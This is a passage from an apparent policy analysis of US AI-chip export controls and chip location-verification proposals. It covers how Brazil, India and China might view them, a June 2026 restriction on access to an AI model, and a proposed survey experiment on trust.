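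Brazilian commentators have complained that the US chip rule treats Brazil unequally. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, points out that the rule describes Brazil as having a higher than normal risk of diversion but names no Brazilian company and gives no evidence of diversion there. American-owned companies do not need the new licence if they send BIS monthly reports, so a Brazilian company building a data centre might need permission that an American competitor would not. The Brazilian government's planned supercomputer, part of a project worth about 1 billion reais, could also need American licences. Unequal treatment was also the weakest point of the chip rules on Franck's test.

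Queiroz reports that the same rule would require Brazilian cloud companies to get American permission before their data centres could supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of computing power used in US export rules. That limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H200 chips, at about 15,800 units each. Operators would also have to find out who ultimately controls their customers. A Brazilian government that wanted to keep data and computing under national control would have reason to object, even if it did not want to help Chinese companies train AI models.

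India was not among the five countries in the November rule, and no Indian official seems to have said publicly whether India would accept location checks on chips. The January 2025 framework, which the Trump administration dropped, would have capped India's chip imports. In February 2026 India and the United States said they would greatly increase trade in technology, including the processors used in data centres. India therefore has reason to avoid a dispute over tracking.

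India's treatment of security cameras may be a better guide to what it would ask of a verifier. In April 2025 it began requiring makers of internet-connected cameras to submit their hardware, software and source code for testing in government-approved laboratories. Officials were mainly worried about Chinese spying, but the rule covers manufacturers from every country. Cameras are much simpler than AI chips, and Nvidia would resist handing over its source code more strongly than most camera makers did. Even so, India's approach resembles the view that whether anyone can check a design matters more than where it comes from. If offered an American location system, Indian officials might first ask for a sample to take apart.

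### The week the United States restricted an AI model

In June 2026 foreign customers saw how quickly the US government could cut them off. On 12 June BIS ordered the American AI company Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a possible way to bypass the safeguards against using them for hacking. Anthropic could not immediately tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The Commerce Department later reversed the ban on Fable 5. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Washington had used export controls on chips before, but never on an AI model.

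The next day the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open model that customers could download and run on their own computers, and advertised it as free of borders. The day after that, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese AI company, promoted its Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers around the world to use open models to control their own fate.

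Graylin and Rosenwasser say that all three releases were responses to the American order. The order could have affected only their timing and advertising, because leading AI models take too long to train to have been developed in response. Sakana's slogan plainly refers to export controls, but there is less evidence that Rio's city government was reacting to an order two days old. The companies also had products to sell, and their advertisements show what they think will worry customers, which is weaker evidence than customers actually leaving.

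Some customers had been moving towards Chinese models for other reasons. On OpenRouter, a service that sends users' requests to different AI models, Chinese open models grew from less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of use among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before June, and low prices probably explain much of it.

The episode is still relevant to the design of chip checks. Customers can keep using a downloaded model whatever its maker or Washington decides, but they can lose access to an online service. A location system that only answers queries is more like a downloaded model, because the chip keeps working if the server stops responding. A system that requires the chip to renew a licence every few months is more like an online service such as Fable 5, and the danger of relying on one is easier for foreign buyers to see after June.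 The reversal may have reassured some of them, but it also confirmed that access depended on decisions in Washington.

### Whether coercing allies made a difference

None of these reactions was mainly about how allies came to adopt American rules. The H20 summons is the most useful case because Chinese officials alleged back doors and remote shutdown when no ally had adopted a chip security rule. Coercing allies was therefore not necessary to produce Chinese distrust. It may still have added to that distrust, since Washington had been pressing the Dutch and Japanese over chipmaking machines since at least 2023, but the regulator complained about American lawmakers and an American company.

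Chinese experts have noticed the US pressure on allies. Zhou Mi told the Global Times in November that the Netherlands had already tightened its controls under American pressure (Ma). He argued that ASML would lose business as a result, but did not claim that Dutch officials would be less honest as inspectors. Yao and Li describe Europe, Japan and South Korea as losing control over their digital infrastructure. Both accounts treat the allies more as victims than as accomplices, which might make a Dutch operator easier for Beijing to accept than an American one.

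The behaviour of buyers is also a poor test of whether states would trust the system to verify a treaty. Malaysia and the UAE agreed to let Americans check chips on their territory in return for access, which they could do without trusting the United States to judge other states fairly. Under a treaty, they would have to rely on the system's reports about China or the United States when their own security might depend on the accuracy of those reports.

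No survey, negotiating record or study appears to separate distrust caused by US coercion of allies from general distrust of the United States. A negotiating record is unlikely to exist, because no governments are known to have negotiated over chip verification. Surveys do measure general distrust. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 37 per cent of people trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53 per cent for the European Union and 27 per cent for China. The questions did not cover chips or how allies came to adopt a rule, and the officials who would negotiate a treaty may hold different views from the public.

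Researchers could use a fairly inexpensive survey experiment to test whether coercion itself affects trust in the location system. They could show officials or arms control experts in India, Brazil and Malaysia the same report that a chip had gone missing, and randomly vary two details: whether Japan and the Netherlands had adopted the system freely or under threat of American penalties, and whether the US Commerce Department or an international body ran the servers. If the way the allies had joined changed how many people believed the report, coercion would matter in itself. If only the choice of server operator did, negotiators could worry less about how the allies had joined and more about who would run the servers. Responses from Chinese officials would be the most valuable, but also probably the hardest to get.
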